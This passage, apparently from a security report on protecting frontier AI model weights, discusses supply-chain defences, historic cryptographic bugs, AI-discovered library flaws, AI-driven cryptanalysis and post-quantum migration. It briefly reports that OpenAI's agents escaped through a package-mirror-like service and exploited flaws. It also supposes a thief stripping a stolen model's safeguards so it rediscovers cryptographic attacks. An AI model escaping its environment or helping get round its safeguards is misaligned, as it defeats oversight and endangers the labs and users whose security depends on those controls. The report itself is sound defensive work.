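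An internal mirror is a laboratory's own store of approved packages, from which its machines install everything. The laboratory can hold back new versions for a few days or weeks while other users run them and may find problems. This delay helps only if those users install the new versions sooner. Freund caught the XZ backdoor because he was running a development version of Debian, and if everyone waited five weeks, the warning would come later too.

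Delaying updates also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, which is dangerous now that models can exploit them quickly, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A laboratory could let urgent fixes through the mirror early, after a model and a human reviewer have checked exactly what changed. The mirror also needs strong protection because it can deliver software to every machine in the cluster. OpenAI's agents escaped through a similar service.

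Blocking outgoing connections is the only defence in the table that demonstrably worked for some SolarWinds customers. They had installed the backdoor, but it could not connect to its operators' servers. This defence doesn't require recognising malicious code. It suits a weight store better than an ordinary office network, because even a server that answers customers' requests rarely needs to open connections to arbitrary outside addresses.

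### Supply-chain rules for software and hardware

The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires every system that reads the most sensitive weights to be in an isolated "weight enclave" with as little software as possible. The laboratory must test and sign all code before it runs there, so a supplier's signature alone isn't enough to get a package in. The AI chips check the laboratory's signatures themselves, so an intruder who controls the rest of the server still can't run unapproved programs on them.

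These rules would probably have kept the SolarWinds and LiteLLM attacks from stealing weights. Network monitoring software such as Orion might not have been allowed into the enclave, and neither backdoor could have sent anything directly to the internet. The XZ backdoor would be harder to stop, because a well-hidden flaw could pass the laboratory's tests and receive its signature. The attacker would still need a way to reach the enclave's SSH service, perhaps through an insider or another compromised machine.

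For hardware, the draft mostly relies on NIST SP 800-161, a guide to managing supply-chain risks. A laboratory following that guide keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranks them by importance and continually reassesses their security. It buys from qualified manufacturers and writes its security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. It also looks into its suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth tier. Before using critical components, it inspects them with methods such as X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical tests.

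The SL5 draft adds requirements for AI chips. Before accepting a delivery, the laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips keep their memory separate from the rest of the server and reject unsigned firmware. Chip makers must guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because someone who alters a chip in the factory could bypass every other protection. For encrypted links between two sites, the laboratory must use encryption devices from at least two manufacturers, one after the other, so that a single corrupt supplier cannot expose the traffic.

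Such rules are hard to follow. GAO reported in *Cybersecurity* (2021) that none of the 23 federal agencies it had reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted the recommended supply-chain practices. Laboratories also have few alternatives to the leading chip makers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that intense demand has shortened development cycles and left the hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. Thiergart and colleagues accept that there may be no second supplier and ask for other safeguards in that case. They also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip makers, but private companies can use it only when they work under government contracts.

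Supplier rules don't suit volunteer projects well. The draft's required inventory covers a laboratory's direct suppliers, but most users got XZ through a Linux distribution. Even a laboratory that traced its dependencies back to XZ would have had no contract to enforce with Collin or Tan. The laboratory could still have noticed that a component on all its servers depended on one exhausted volunteer and a newcomer whom nobody had met, and then paid for help or removed the component. The draft also allows a laboratory to take the more drastic step of developing a critical component in-house when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable.

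Attackers who use models threaten firmware more than hardware, because they can corrupt firmware by breaking into a manufacturer's computers. Under the SL5 draft, AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This would stop an intruder on the laboratory's network from installing malicious firmware, but a manufacturer whose build system was infected, as SolarWinds' was, would sign it unknowingly.

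## Flaws in cryptographic software

Signed firmware, encrypted disks and remote logins all depend on cryptographic algorithms such as ciphers, which scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A mistake in the software that carries out an algorithm can expose the data even if the mathematics has no weakness.

OpenSSL (2026), the project behind the most widely used library of cryptographic code, announced one such mistake on 9 June. Programs can safely encrypt many messages under one key if they give each message a different number, called a nonce. When a program used the standard cipher AES in a mode called OCB, one of OpenSSL's functions silently discarded the nonce. All messages under the same key were then encrypted with the same nonce, which destroyed their confidentiality. The mistake was in OpenSSL's code, not in the design of AES or OCB. The damage was probably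 small, because OpenSSL's documentation already advised against using that function and ordinary web connections don't use OCB.

When a laboratory encrypts its weights, it has to guard a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of terabytes of data. An attacker who has copied an encrypted backup then needs only the key. If the program that generated the key was predictable, the attacker can guess the key. If a server that uses the key leaks its memory, the attacker may be able to read the key from the leaked data. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the key is so small.

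### Debian's predictable keys, 2006 to 2008

A program that makes keys should collect data that outsiders can't guess, mix it into a pool and derive each key from the pool. Debian distributed an altered copy of OpenSSL that never added this data. According to the Debian Wiki, a maintainer disabled two identical lines of code to silence warnings from a debugging tool. One line was unnecessary, but the other added the data to the pool. The maintainer had discussed the change with OpenSSL's developers, and nobody objected.

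The only thing that still varied was the process ID, the number Linux assigns to each running program, which had 32,767 possible values. The results also differed between three types of processor. For any given kind and length of key, the number of possible keys was therefore

3 × (2¹⁵ − 1) = 98,301.

A sound 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker making a thousand guesses a second could try all of Debian's keys in under two minutes.

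According to *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), the faulty version first appeared on 17 September 2006. Debian announced the flaw 20 months later, on 13 May 2008. The blog post *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes how its author noticed the problem almost a year before the announcement but did not report it.

The flaw exposed keys for remote logins, private networks and websites. It also weakened some encrypted file systems, so anyone with an old copy of the encrypted files might eventually read them. Installing the repaired software did not fix existing keys. Böck's *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) found weak Debian keys in 855 of 355,055 records that organisations use for signing email, including records belonging to Cisco and Oracle.

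### Heartbleed, 2012 to 2014

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, has an optional "heartbeat" message that checks whether a connection is still working. One computer sends some data and states its length, and the other should send the same data back. OpenSSL's code didn't check that the stated length was correct. If the stated length was greater than the actual length, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time.

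The Heartbleed flaw was introduced in OpenSSL 1.0.1 in March 2012 and remained until 7 April 2014. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) reports that up to 66 per cent of websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public. The true share was probably lower, because that figure counts all sites whose server software usually relied on OpenSSL, including those running unaffected versions.

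The leaked memory could contain passwords, customers' data and the server's own private key. Ordinary logs did not record the attack, so careful owners had to replace their keys without knowing whether anyone had taken them.

### ROCA, 2012 to 2017

RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. Software should choose those primes at random. To save time, a library on security chips made by Infineon chose only primes with a particular mathematical structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search.

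The researchers who discovered the flaw, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, called it ROCA. They estimated that an attacker could recover a common 2,048-bit key for at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key for less than $100. The structure was also visible in the public half of the key, so an attacker could quickly identify weak keys.

Infineon had sold affected chips since at least 2012, and the researchers announced the flaw in October 2017. It exposed about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, some hardware security keys and the chips that protect disk encryption on many laptops. The chips had passed formal security certification, which evidently missed the weakness. Owners can now test their keys for both the ROCA and Debian flaws with a tool by Böck (2024), described in *badkeys*.

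### Juniper's altered random number generator, 2012 to 2015

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls encrypted traffic between offices. For each connection they needed random numbers that an eavesdropper could not predict. Juniper produced these with a generator called Dual EC, whose security depends on a constant built into the code. Whoever chooses the constant can keep a matching secret that lets them predict the generator's future output from a small sample. Cryptographers had publicly warned of this in 2007.

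Juniper had chosen its own constant for the first generator and intended to pass that generator's output through a second one, which would have hidden it. Checkoway and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the software after the incident, found that a programming error caused it to skip the second generator. In 2012, an intruder in Juniper's systems replaced the constant with a different one.

Juniper shipped the altered software to customers for about three years before it announced the problem in December 2015. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new constant could decrypt customers' private traffic only by intercepting it, and the firewalls would have shown no sign of it. An independent rebuild would not have exposed the change, because it was in the source code.

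### How common such flaws are

None of these failures involved an attack on AES or a general advance against RSA. To study how typical this is, Blessing and colleagues collected 312 vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2020 in eight open-source cryptographic libraries. Of those with a recorded cause, 37.2 per cent were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, as in Heartbleed, and 27.2 per cent were cryptographic mistakes. Among the most severe flaws, the cryptographic share was 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the scoring system.

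*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) later revised these figures. It found that memory errors caused or worsened 48.4 per cent of flaws in libraries written in C and C++, languages that leave memory management largely to the programmer. Across all libraries, 27.5 per cent of flaws were cryptographic mistakes and another 19.4 per cent were side channels, such as calculation times that reveal the key.

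In the 2021 study, the median flaw went unpatched for 4.18 years after the release of the first affected version. That figure covers 201 flaws in three libraries, with medians ranging from 1.65 years in GnuTLS to 12.43 years in Mozilla's library. Many users are exposed for longer because they install patches late.

Larger libraries also have more flaws. OpenSSL gained roughly one known vulnerability for every thousand lines of added code. Google removed 70 per cent of the code when it created its own version, BoringSSL, and so avoided 24 of 59 later OpenSSL flaws. A system for storing model weights needs only a few cryptographic functions, so a laboratory could remove a similar share of the code.

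*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014), a study by Lazar and colleagues, examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities and attributed 83 per cent of them to applications that misused a library. A laboratory that encrypts its weights with a well-tested library therefore still has to check its own code that creates, stores and passes on the keys.

### What AI found in 2026

The start-up AISLE began running an AI system on OpenSSL's code in August 2025. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the system found all twelve of the flaws OpenSSL fixed on 27 January 2026. OpenSSL rated at least one of them high severity.

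The June advisory covered 18 more flaws. The only high-severity one, a memory error in the code that checks signed messages, might have let an attacker run commands. OpenSSL credits its discovery to Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported seven of the others, two of which other people also reported. AISLE's staff reported another two. In total, people at AI companies or working with their models had a part in finding ten of the 18. But the advisory mostly names people, not their tools, so AI may have found more or fewer than ten.

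Gaynor's seven flaws differ from most of those in the study by Blessing and colleagues because all involve a missing or faulty cryptographic step and none is a memory error. They include the discarded nonce, a typo that made a certificate check useless, and a function that accepted forged empty messages because it never calculated the value it was supposed to compare. Another flaw could let a malicious partner recover a private key after a few exchanges. It was the only one of the 18 that affected OpenSSL's FIPS modules, the parts built to meet US government standards.

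Programmers have long searched for memory errors with fuzzers, tools that feed a program many odd inputs and watch for crashes. A missing check usually doesn't cause a crash, so noticing it requires knowing what the code is for. If Anthropic's models found Gaynor's seven flaws, which seems likely, they are good at a kind of review that until recently required an expert.

Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported two of the nine OpenSSL flaws in Mraz (2026), *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*. He and OpenAI also wrote the fix for one of them. On 13 August, OpenSSL had announced a third flaw from the same collaboration. All three were of low severity.

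The findings in wolfSSL, a smaller library popular for embedded devices, were more serious. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA* describes a flaw that let an attacker forge the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. wolfSSL's maintainers rated the flaw critical. Whether an installation was vulnerable depended on which signature methods it had enabled. Lutra Security's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026) lists as affected every version from 3.12.0, released in 2017, until the fix in April 2026.

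Another wolfSSL flaw affected messages of more than four gigabytes. According to the project's list of flaws, published by Openwall (2026), a check meant to detect tampering failed on such messages in an encryption mode called EAX, so an attacker could replace the first four gigabytes without detection. Calif found the flaw with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. Few programs encrypt single messages that large, so ordinary use might never have revealed the problem, but a file of model weights can be hundreds of times larger. A laboratory should test its encryption software on files the size of its weights.

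### Why old code still had flaws

Some of the flaws that AISLE found in OpenSSL dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. They survived decades of expert review and the much greater attention that Heartbleed brought, which suggests that age and a good reputation are weaker evidence of security than many people assumed.

Human reviewers seem to have done better with the most important code. Many of the June flaws were in functions for encrypted email, certificate management and other specialised tasks, and several affected only unusual configurations. The August flaws mostly let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its memory. The advisories therefore don't show that attackers could have read ordinary web traffic. A laboratory should still remove or disable the cryptographic functions it doesn't use, because few people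 may have examined them closely.

Researchers don't seem to be running out of flaws to find. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that each library fixed about a dozen more in late September. One of the OpenSSL flaws could leak fragments of a program's memory, as Heartbleed did, according to *OpenSSL Fixes DTLS Memory Leak* (Lojo, 2026). These totals can't show whether a library is getting safer, because some of the new flaws come from new code and more people are searching.

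Different searchers also find the same flaws. AISLE says it reported a memory error in OpenSSL's AES code on 6 January and that Anthropic reported it independently 63 days later. For four of the nine flaws in the August advisory, at least two people or teams had sent independent reports. An attacker with a similar model could presumably find them too. OpenSSL learned of June's most serious flaw on 27 April and released a fix 43 days later. In the meantime, anyone else who found it could have used it.

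Open-source libraries at least get this scrutiny. Infineon's library and Juniper's firewall software were closed-source, like much data-centre firmware. Outsiders can examine such code only in its compiled form, which is harder than reading source code, and attackers who find flaws have no reason to report them.

### Code with a machine-checked proof

Some cryptographic code comes with a mathematical proof that it is correct. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the code should compute, and then prove that the code matches it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. Testing, by contrast, can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

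HACL*, a library started by researchers at Microsoft and the French institute Inria, has proofs that its code gives the right answers, never reads or writes outside the memory it should use, and never lets secret values affect which instructions it runs or which memory addresses it uses. The last property blocks many side channels. Verified code is also fast enough for everyday use. Firefox has used code from HACL* since 2017, and Google's BoringSSL uses arithmetic code from a similar project called Fiat Cryptography.

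A proof takes for granted the specification, which people write and can get wrong, and usually the compiler, which translates the code into processor instructions. In 2024, Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield showed that a common compiler had turned carefully written post-quantum code into instructions whose timing revealed the secret key. That code had no proof, but a proof about the source code alone would not have prevented the problem. Some projects avoid this problem by proving properties of the processor instructions themselves, but they still have to assume that the processor works as described, and its power use or hidden optimisations can leak secrets.

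A proof also covers only the code included in it. Among the four older failures, a proof of memory safety covering the heartbeat code would have ruled out Heartbleed. A proof of the encryption code would probably have missed Debian's flaw, because such proofs normally assume that the key is random. Infineon's library might also have passed verification if the specification had described the company's shortcut. A proof of Juniper's whole generator should have revealed that the second stage never ran. It would have caught the altered constant only if the specification had fixed the correct value and the intruder could not have changed the specification as well.

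Verified libraries have had flaws in the parts outside their proofs. In late 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found one in libcrux, a library by the company Cryspen that combines verified and unverified code. On certain ARM processors, libcrux calculated the standard function SHA-3 incorrectly, so post-quantum keys and signatures that relied on SHA-3 came out wrong. The mistake was in a short, hand-written substitute for an instruction that those processors lack. The proofs depended on this substitute being correct. Ordinary testing on the affected processors would have exposed the mistake.

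## AI advances against the mathematics of encryption

An encryption method can fail even if its code is perfect, because someone may find a quick way to solve the mathematical problem it relies on. AI models began contributing to such discoveries in 2026. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, but did not name the methods. Laboratories use different mathematics to protect weights in storage, weights in transit and the software around them, so the consequences of a discovery depend on which mathematics it breaks.

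### What each kind of mathematics protects

A symmetric cipher, usually AES, protects stored weights, using one secret key to encrypt and decrypt them. An AES-256 key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and no published attack is much faster than trying them all. A large quantum computer could in theory cut the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many to carry out. If AES were broken, anyone who had copied an encrypted backup could read the weights without the key.

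Before two machines can use a symmetric cipher over a network, they have to agree on a key while others may be listening. Most do this with elliptic curves. Each machine chooses a secret number k, multiplies an agreed point G on the curve by it, and sends the result, kG. Each then multiplies what it received by its own secret number, and both arrive at the same value. An eavesdropper sees G and kG but needs k. On the common 256-bit curves, the best published general method for finding k takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

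If this key exchange were broken, an attacker who had recorded a transfer of weights could decrypt it. The attacker might not even need to record terabytes of data. Servers often fetch the key to stored weights over the network, and a recording of that brief connection could be enough to decrypt a stolen backup.

Digital signatures protect software updates, firmware, the certificates that identify servers, and attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the code it is running. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Most signatures rely on elliptic curves or RSA. An attacker who could work out a private key from the public one could sign malicious firmware as the chip maker. This would achieve what the SolarWinds intruders did, but the attacker would not need to break into the supplier.

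Forged signatures are probably the greatest danger to weights, because they could let an intruder run code on machines where the weights are already decrypted. Recorded traffic matters less for weights than for diplomatic secrets. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, but a frontier model's lead lasts less than a year, so its recorded weights would be valuable only if a practical attack arrived within months.

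### HAWK, the factoring records and the lattice result

A large enough quantum computer could quickly break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have spent years designing replacements for these systems, known as post-quantum cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years, and nobody had deployed it.

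In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, and usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength of a key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps would leave it able to withstand only about 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Human researchers have also broken candidates at this stage. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which had survived almost five years of review, in about an hour on a single processor core. The HAWK result is therefore better evidence that such research has become cheap than that models can do what people can't.

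The factoring records are less worrying. Researchers use a public list of challenge numbers to measure how well they can find the primes behind an RSA key. A team factored the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020. In 2026, AI-assisted efforts factored the 862-bit RSA-260 and, 16 days later, the 896-bit RSA-896, as the news site PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. With the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, the work needed to factor N grows roughly as

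exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, factoring RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as factoring RSA-250, but factoring a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about 35 billion times as much as RSA-896. The records don't endanger 2,048-bit keys unless someone finds a much better method.

The lattice result concerns the replacements themselves. NIST (2024) published the first three post-quantum standards in August of that year. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In ML-KEM, the public key gives a table of numbers A and a list b, where

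b = As + e.

Here s is the secret and e is a set of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find s with ordinary algebra.

ML-KEM's lattices are structured, meaning a fixed rule generates the table from a much shorter list. In ML-KEM-768, the middle of its three sizes, 2,304 numbers determine all 589,824 entries. The structure makes the method fast and its keys small, but also gives attackers a pattern to look for.

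On 30 November, Anthropic published a new theoretical attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind both standards. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* reports that the attack needs a quantum computer and is considerably slower than existing methods at today's key sizes, beating them only for much larger keys. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion.

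A new attack can be faster than an old one on large keys but useless on smaller ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps on a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(0.2n + 100). The new attack takes fewer steps only when n is greater than 1,000. At n = 700, it takes 2²⁴⁰ steps, while the old one takes 2²¹⁰. Such results still matter because later researchers may reduce the constant in the exponent, which is 100 here.

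*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Anthropic still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Filippo Valsorda found the result somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the laboratories are attacking these standards and have found nothing worse. His view is reasonable for now, but the next model could change that.

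### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the lattice result, NSA issued a joint statement with the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). The agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. They judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". NSA separately told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

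That night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance and urged organisations everywhere to move as soon as possible. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti as calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

NSA's technical guidance sets out six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography each system uses. It advises operators to look especially for methods outside NSA's approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. That wording covers P-256 and Curve25519, the two 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet. Where post-quantum signatures aren't available yet, NSA suggests P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as stopgaps. The guidance does not state that anyone has broken or weakened a particular algorithm.

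From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Because NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware, he also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because NSA already required P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA in earlier guidance and would probably have written the same list without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm missing from the list isn't necessarily insecure.

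People with inside information made more alarming statements, but hardly more precise ones. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in an unusual way. Soghoian (2026) collects these remarks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had not named any algorithms either.

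Others urged calm. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

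On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "have always existed", are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat.

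This establishes that the weaknesses exist, but not how serious they are. It also suggests that AES is unaffected, because replacing RSA and elliptic curves would do little good if the cipher that encrypts the data were weak. A laboratory therefore has more reason to worry about its transfers and signatures than about its encrypted disks.

### How much a "broken" curve would matter

Cryptographers call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack that takes clearly fewer steps than its designers promised. Breaking the elliptic curve P-256 is meant to require 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 11 trillion years on computers that perform a billion billion steps a second. An attack with 2¹¹⁰ steps would count as a break but still take 41 million years on the same computers, while one with 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. int08h (2026) notes in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* that no public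 paper shows where P-256 now falls on this scale.

AI laboratories can rely less on the agencies' assurance than most organisations can. Valsorda suggests that a threat could be immediate but not widespread if few attackers can afford the attack. Model weights are among the few targets that might justify the expense. The strongest attackers RAND considers have up to $1 billion for a single operation, and the leading states also have large supercomputers.

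If each attack took that much computation, an attacker would probably target signatures first. Two machines normally create new secrets whenever they connect, so decrypting recorded traffic might take a separate attack for each connection. But a chip maker may use the same signing key for years, and the key's public half is available to anyone. An attacker who broke that key could sign forged firmware for every machine that relies on it.

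The discoveries also give laboratories another secret to protect, and a mathematical attack, unlike the weights, might fit on a few pages. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks on common cryptography. A thief who stole one of those models might be able to remove the safeguards, have the model rediscover the attack and use it against another laboratory.

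### Restrictions on further research

Even before the warnings, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", The Information reported on 30 November. A week later, the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research by AI companies, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. The rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their work. Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed.

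There is a case for some secrecy, because a published attack would help criminals while most organisations still use the old encryption methods. But according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry and independent experts say that controls on research would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found encryption weaknesses, so a foreign laboratory with a similar model could probably find them too. Anthropic also argues that it must test what a model can do before releasing it. Delaying publication until the most important systems have moved to new methods seems easier to justify than stopping the research, which would leave defenders unaware of what attackers may discover.

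The pause also affects weight security, because it stops a laboratory from using its strongest model to attack, and so test, the mathematics of the encryption that protects its own weights.

### Replacements that rest on lattices

The agencies are asking organisations to replace RSA and elliptic curves with methods based largely on structured lattices, just as Anthropic reports less long-term confidence in such lattices. The advice still makes sense because somebody has found a real but undisclosed weakness in older cryptography, while the published lattice attack is slower than existing attacks at the sizes in use. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's lattice results and remains confident in its standards. But it would be unwise to rely on lattices alone for decades.

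A hybrid scheme reduces this risk by running an old and a new key exchange side by side. The machines derive their session key from both results, for instance by feeding them into a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to learn the key. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now accepts them. Valsorda thinks it changed its position because the most widely available option is a hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519.

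If Valsorda is also right about 256-bit curves, the older half of that hybrid would add little protection, and the connection's security would depend almost entirely on its lattice-based half. A hybrid of ML-KEM and P-384 would be a better hedge, at least until someone extends the attack to larger curves.

An AI laboratory can also use cryptographic methods whose keys or signatures are inconveniently large for the public internet. FrodoKEM, a key exchange that uses unstructured lattices, has public keys of about 15 kilobytes in its middle size, 13 times as large as those of ML-KEM-768. The extra size burdens a website that opens millions of short connections but is negligible in a transfer of several terabytes. The laboratory can sign updates and firmware with SLH-DSA, NIST's third standard from 2024, which relies only on hash functions. Its smallest signatures are nearly eight kilobytes,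 compared with 64 bytes for P-256, but the difference hardly matters in a firmware file of many megabytes.

A laboratory could even do without public-key exchange for the most sensitive link between two of its data centres. Trusted staff could carry a random symmetric key to both sites, and the machines could mix it into every session key. An eavesdropper who broke both elliptic-curve and lattice-based encryption would still lack that key. The laboratory would have to protect the couriers and replace the key regularly, which is practical for a few sites but not for thousands of customers.

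### Moving to new algorithms

Key exchange is easier to move to post-quantum cryptography than signatures are, because a new method protects each connection as soon as both ends support it. Signatures take longer. Machines accept a certificate if they can trace it back to a root, a public key they trust in advance. Hurst points out that adding a post-quantum root doesn't protect a machine that still trusts the old one, since an attacker could forge certificates under the old root. The laboratory has to find every such machine and remove the old root from it.

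Most official deadlines were set before the December warnings. NIST's plan is in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, which means people can still use them at their own risk. NSA has an earlier deadline for its own list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

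| Deadline | Whose systems | Requirement or goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases follow NSA's post-quantum list | Otto |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving, with critical systems earlier | Anthropic |
| 2029 | Organisations generally | Google's recommended date for moving | Sabin |
| 2030 | Most important US government systems | Post-quantum key exchange | Matishak and Martin |
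| After 2030 | Users of NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated | Ivezic |
| 1 January 2031 | High-priority UK systems | Most important work complete | Hurst |
| 2031 | Most important US government systems | Post-quantum signatures | Matishak and Martin |
| 2035 | All US government agencies | Finish moving | Matishak and Martin |

NIST now plans to replace its timetable with a faster one. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own moves to take several years, so meeting their new date will take considerable effort, and their commitment to it suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The new date leaves the least time for signatures, which matter most for securing the weights.

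Soghoian warns that a rushed change can cost more and take important systems down. Newly written cryptographic code may also contain more mistakes than the code it replaces. A laboratory can limit these risks by starting with the few links and signing keys that could expose the weights, and testing each change before extending it to the rest of the company.

It should also expect to change algorithms again. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it. This requires keeping an inventory of where each algorithm is used, making the choice of algorithm a setting that staff can change, and rehearsing the change on live systems. Old algorithms also need to be disabled, because a system that still accepts them may let an attacker downgrade a connection to the weakest one.

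Hardware is the hardest part to change. A chip's method for checking its firmware's signature may be built permanently into its circuits, and NSA warns that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could force expensive replacements. Hurst advises buyers to ask suppliers to demonstrate how they would change that method. If the change would require replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. A laboratory ordering thousands of AI chips would benefit from asking before it signs the contract, because it may have to rely on those chips to protect its weights for years.

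## Protecting weights while chips are using them

An AI chip can't compute with encrypted weights. To produce each word of an answer, it multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, and the result is right only if the chip has the true values. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this problem. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.)

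The weights also stay readable for as long as a server runs. When the server starts, it decrypts them and loads them into the memory of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. *CloakLM* points out that common AI software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to rebuild the model.

Confidential computing is meant to stop even an administrator from copying the weights from memory, by having the chips, instead of the operating system, control which program may read it.

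### How approved code gets the key

Confidential computing starts with an isolated region of memory, often called an enclave, that the processor reserves for one program or virtual machine. The processor blocks everything else from accessing it, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides a machine between tenants. It also encrypts data on its way to this memory and disables debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing. Intel sells this technology as SGX and TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP.

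The isolation has to extend to the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a protected area of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls. The processor's enclave encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them inside the protected area.

The next step is a measured start-up, in which the machine calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The hashes cover the start-up process, the operating system and the program that will load the weights. They only record what is running, so another system has to determine whether that software can be trusted.

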